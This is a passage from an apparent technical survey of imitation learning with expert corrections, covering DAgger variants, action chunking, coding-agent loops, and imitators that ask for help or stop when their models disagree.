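An expert can help the learner without finishing the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested short teacher continuations from the learner's own states in question answering, a text-based household game and command-line programming. In question answering, most of the gain came from the teacher's first two or three turns. In the household game, five turns worked better than one, perhaps because a single turn can be too brief to show how to recover. Short continuations beat the best clone trained on full demonstrations in question answering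 and programming, with teacher costs 20% and 83% lower, respectively.

Labels on the student's states can teach it to avoid mistakes as well as recover from them, so higher success doesn't necessarily mean better recovery. *PivotOPD* (2026) trains agents on avoidance and recovery separately. To teach avoidance, a teacher finds the turn where a run went wrong and supplies a better action. To teach recovery, the student continues from the state after the mistake with a hint, then learns to produce the same recovery without it. Researchers could train one agent on each part alone and put both in the same bad states. If recovery has to be taught directly, only the agent trained on recoveries should do much better there.

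### Habits that corrections leave in place

A person correcting a robot may find DAgger's constant switching between human and machine hard to handle. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes a variant, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which the person decides when to take over and returns control once the robot is safe.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal et al., 2026) used semi-automated expert corrections to test whether action chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If it does, corrections should reduce the need for chunking, and robots that take a new observation after every action should benefit most from them.

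Zeng and colleagues trained clones of two scripted demonstrators to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop in simulation. One demonstrator chose its actions from the current and previous states, which the clone could also see. The clone could not see the other demonstrator's plans, how many steps it would pause, or how many times it would repeat its alignment movements. The researchers trained the clones on 200 demonstrations from each demonstrator, then added three rounds of 40 corrections.

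Corrections slightly shortened the best chunk length for clones of the simpler demonstrator, but made no noticeable difference for clones of the demonstrator with hidden plans. Compounding error mattered more with less data. With only 100 demonstrations, even clones of the simpler demonstrator did best when they carried out four actions at a time.

The remaining failures explain why corrections had so little effect. The corrections fixed missed insertions and trouble with screwing in the leg, but some clones still repeatedly lined the gripper up with the leg without picking it up. A clone's input is two frames, which don't show whether it is on its first attempt or its tenth. The demonstrator that provided the corrections had this information, so the corrections had the same ambiguity as the original data and may even have reinforced the repetition.

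Giving the clone more frames of its history worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the same demonstrator, clones given 12 to 20 frames and using chunks shorter than four actions succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs. The best clone given two frames succeeded in 90.6% and needed chunks of six actions.

Lee's drone also kept copying its last command after training on expert corrections. Seeing more history helped Zeng's robots, but the drone copied its recent history. Corrections are enough only if the clone can tell from its inputs when a correction applies, and training makes it do so.

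Coding agents may also keep getting stuck in loops because filtering removes training examples of getting out of them. Among runs without a submission, Lauffer and colleagues' judge classified about 44 as stuck in loops for the model trained on 3,000 more demonstrations, and about 49 for their best model with takeovers. Before training, they had removed runs that repeated an action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. This filter would also discard runs in which the expert got the student out of a loop. Without it, the number stuck in loops fell to about 35, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 40.0% to 36.4%. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the pattern is only suggestive.

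### What corrections do to each explanation

If a clone fails because small random errors accumulate, corrections can stop the accumulation without removing the noise, as in the earlier example of a clone that halves its displacement at every step. None of the experiments above measured error-incoherence before and after corrections, and a fall in total error wouldn't show whether corrections had reduced bias, variance or both.

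Whether expert labels remove a habit depends on its cause. Labels removed Mario's habit by filling the gap in the examples that caused it, but labels from the same demonstrator couldn't remove the table-leg habit because it came from missing information.

Corrections can make a clone look much more goal-directed than it is. The robot that always goes *forward* into the wall had a maximum-entropy goal-directedness of 0.29 for the demonstrator's goal. If the operator labels that state *return* and the robot learns the label, the score rises to the maximum of 1.39. The robot can reach this score by memorizing one action, without any information about what lies at the end of the path.

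The expert's labels rule out some goals. Suppose a cloned CoinRun player has learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. In a level with the coin in the middle, it runs past the coin and the demonstrator tells it to turn back. That correction is inconsistent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end. DAgger collects such corrections efficiently because a clone with the wrong goal goes to the states where the two goals require different actions. But if every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, the clone never reaches such a state, and more rounds of DAgger won't help.

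The expert's labels don't show why an action is right. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. DAgger treats all disagreements with the driver as equally bad. Once the car goes over the edge, the driver's steering is easy to predict because it stays straight. A learner that can't copy the driver perfectly on the road could therefore reduce its total disagreement by driving off the cliff early.

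An alternative, AggreVaTe, also shows the learner what its actions lead to. The learner drives until a random moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and the system records the total penalty from there on. Training favors actions with a low recorded penalty, and driving off the cliff now has a very high one. These records supply some of the information about untried actions that a planner needs and that ordinary recordings can lack.

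However, the recorded costs are measured with an expert driving the rest of the way. The expert can safely drive a narrow road between two cliffs, so if that road is the quickest route, its recorded cost is low. The learner may then choose that road and fall off, even if it could have managed a longer, safer one.

Corrections weaken the argument for option-keeping from Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem, which applies only when no training state is within reach. After a round of DAgger, the states the clone drifted into are training states, and swapping their rewards may produce goals that no longer fit the labels. What to expect in those states then depends on the operator's labels rather than on how many goals favor each action. Suppose the robot is at the wall with the way back blocked. Labeling that state *stop* rules out every goal that makes staying on strictly better there, while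 labeling it *hub* rules out every goal that strictly favors shutdown.

Expert corrections supply the expert's action only in the states that were labeled. Suppose the corrected robot goes through a door that locks behind it, into a room it has never visited. The theorem may apply again there, provided the robot has learned a goal and the other assumptions hold. DAgger's guarantee covers the states the clone reaches in the environment where it trained. A stronger gust, a new town or a broken sensor can still take the clone to states the data don't cover.

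### A learned goal or more examples

Li and colleagues' agents did better on software problems that weren't in their training data, so they learned more than the corrections to particular runs. But a failed edit or a search in the wrong file looks much the same across projects, so the agents could have learned to recover from common mistakes without understanding any better what the user wanted.

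A model can fail to learn a rule even when its examples imply it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) used a DAgger-like method to repair programs that language models had written to predict the effects of actions. The language model received examples that distinguished a rare rule from the alternatives but still didn't infer it. A goal could be just as hard to infer from corrections, especially if only a few of them reveal it.

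A test with held-out disturbances could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose researchers disturb a delivery car in five ways: a side wind, a skid, a missed turn, a fallen tree and a closed road. They train one clone with DAgger on every disturbance except the fallen tree, and give a second clone the same amount of extra data from undisturbed driving. The researchers then test both clones on the fallen tree and repeat the experiment, leaving out each of the other disturbances in turn.

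If the corrections taught only specific recoveries, the corrected clone should do better than the other clone in new states that resemble the labeled ones, and about as badly elsewhere. To test this, the researchers would have to compare the states as well as the names of the disturbances, because a side wind and a skid can both leave a car half a meter off center.

Suppose the uncorrected clone gets past the tree in 20% of runs and the corrected one in 60%. The corrected clone has learned something that carries over, but it might be a general habit of steering around obstacles. To test whether the clone steers toward a goal, the researchers would put the tree at a fork with two detours, each leading to a different destination. They would show the car its destination and change it between runs. If both destinations are equally likely on each run, a clone that always takes the same detour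 or picks one at random will be right half the time. It would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row.

The corrections should not include a tree at that fork, because otherwise the clone might have memorized which detour goes with which destination. As in the earlier tests, the researchers should also check separately that the clone can drive each detour.

### Imitators that ask for help or stop

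An imitator can also notice that its data don't settle what to do and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one for environments that never restart, where a single mistake can have permanent effects. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates the weight of each one as it sees more of the demonstrator's actions. Before it acts, it consults every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at least as high, itself included. Then it sets

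> probability of taking action a = the lowest probability that any of these models gives to a

These probabilities can add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act. If one model gives *left* 0.7 and *right* 0.3 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3.

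Now suppose the imitator controls the robot in the unfamiliar state. One model predicts *forward* because it assumes the demonstrator acts out of habit, and another predicts *return* because it assumes the demonstrator wants to reach the goal. Each gives the other's action a probability of zero, so if both have enough weight, the robot always asks the demonstrator what to do. It only has to know that both explanations fit the recordings, not which one is right.

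If the true demonstrator is among the models consulted, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. It can still make actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes more likely. Suppose the first model in the left-right example is the true one, so the demonstrator goes *right* with probability 0.3. The imitator goes right by itself with probability 0.3. It also asks the demonstrator with probability 0.3, and the demonstrator then goes right with probability 0.3, which adds 0.09 for a total of 0.39. Over many steps, such differences multiply.

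Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on this growth. For an event that has probability p over t steps when the demonstrator is in control, the probability with the imitator in control is at most roughly

> t²s / [log(t²s / 27p)]³, where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator's initial weight on the true demonstrator is w, and the formula leaves out a small correction. The bound falls toward zero as p does, but very slowly. With four actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 100 steps, it drops below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−2,000,000). The bound also doesn't cover cases where the true demonstrator drops out of the set of models consulted, which have a probability of up to α/w, or 1% here. A smaller α makes those cases rarer but makes s much larger.

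The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three demanding clients. It had about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the cases that needed a recommendation, and no client left.

The computation required is a much greater obstacle for realistic demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that run in linear time as models, with less initial weight on longer programs. That makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are about 2^1000 possible programs of 1,000 bits. The upper bound on its queries to the demonstrator also grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the weight on the true demonstrator, so the bound is astronomically large for a demonstrator that takes a long program to describe.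 Early training on the demonstrator's actions can raise w if most wrong models soon make bad predictions. Cohen and colleagues accept that the true demonstrator often won't be among the models.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses a similar idea with far fewer models. The learner has full demonstrations from a training environment, but its recordings from a new environment show only the states an expert visited, not the expert's actions. For example, a car company might have steering data from one city and only dashcam video from another.

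Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a few others, called validators, that fit them equally well. The car follows the main policy until a validator disagrees, then stops. A small number of validators can be enough. Suppose K validators and one extra policy are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the main policy, so the extra one disagrees before all the validators do at most 1/(K + 1) of the time, or 10% with nine validators. They use this argument to show that a suitable set of validators will usually stop the car before it departs from the expert, even though nobody knows which policy is the expert's.

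For deterministic policies and n runs from each environment, the frequency with which the learner stops in the training environment shrinks roughly as √(log(number of policies)/n). Its extra loss in the new environment before it stops, as a share of the largest possible loss, shrinks at about the same rate. For a million policies and 1,000 runs, the expression is about 0.12, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure from Foster and colleagues for plain cloning was 0.014, but that applies only if the environment doesn't change.

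Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version on a simulated moon lander. The clone learned from 30 landings without wind, plus the states but not the actions from 30 landings with wind. With three validators and a suitable threshold for disagreement, it rarely handed over control without wind but did so reliably in wind. No efficient implementation of the full algorithm is known yet for policies that choose actions at random. If no available policy matches the expert, the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows.

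The basic guarantee counts only the costs before the car stops, so a car that halts on a railway crossing would satisfy it despite the danger. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyze a version in which the expert takes over and the cost of the whole run counts. The car usually hands over before leaving the path the expert would have taken, so the expert doesn't need to rescue it from a bad position. This requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, so the guarantee doesn't cover places where no demonstrator has driven.
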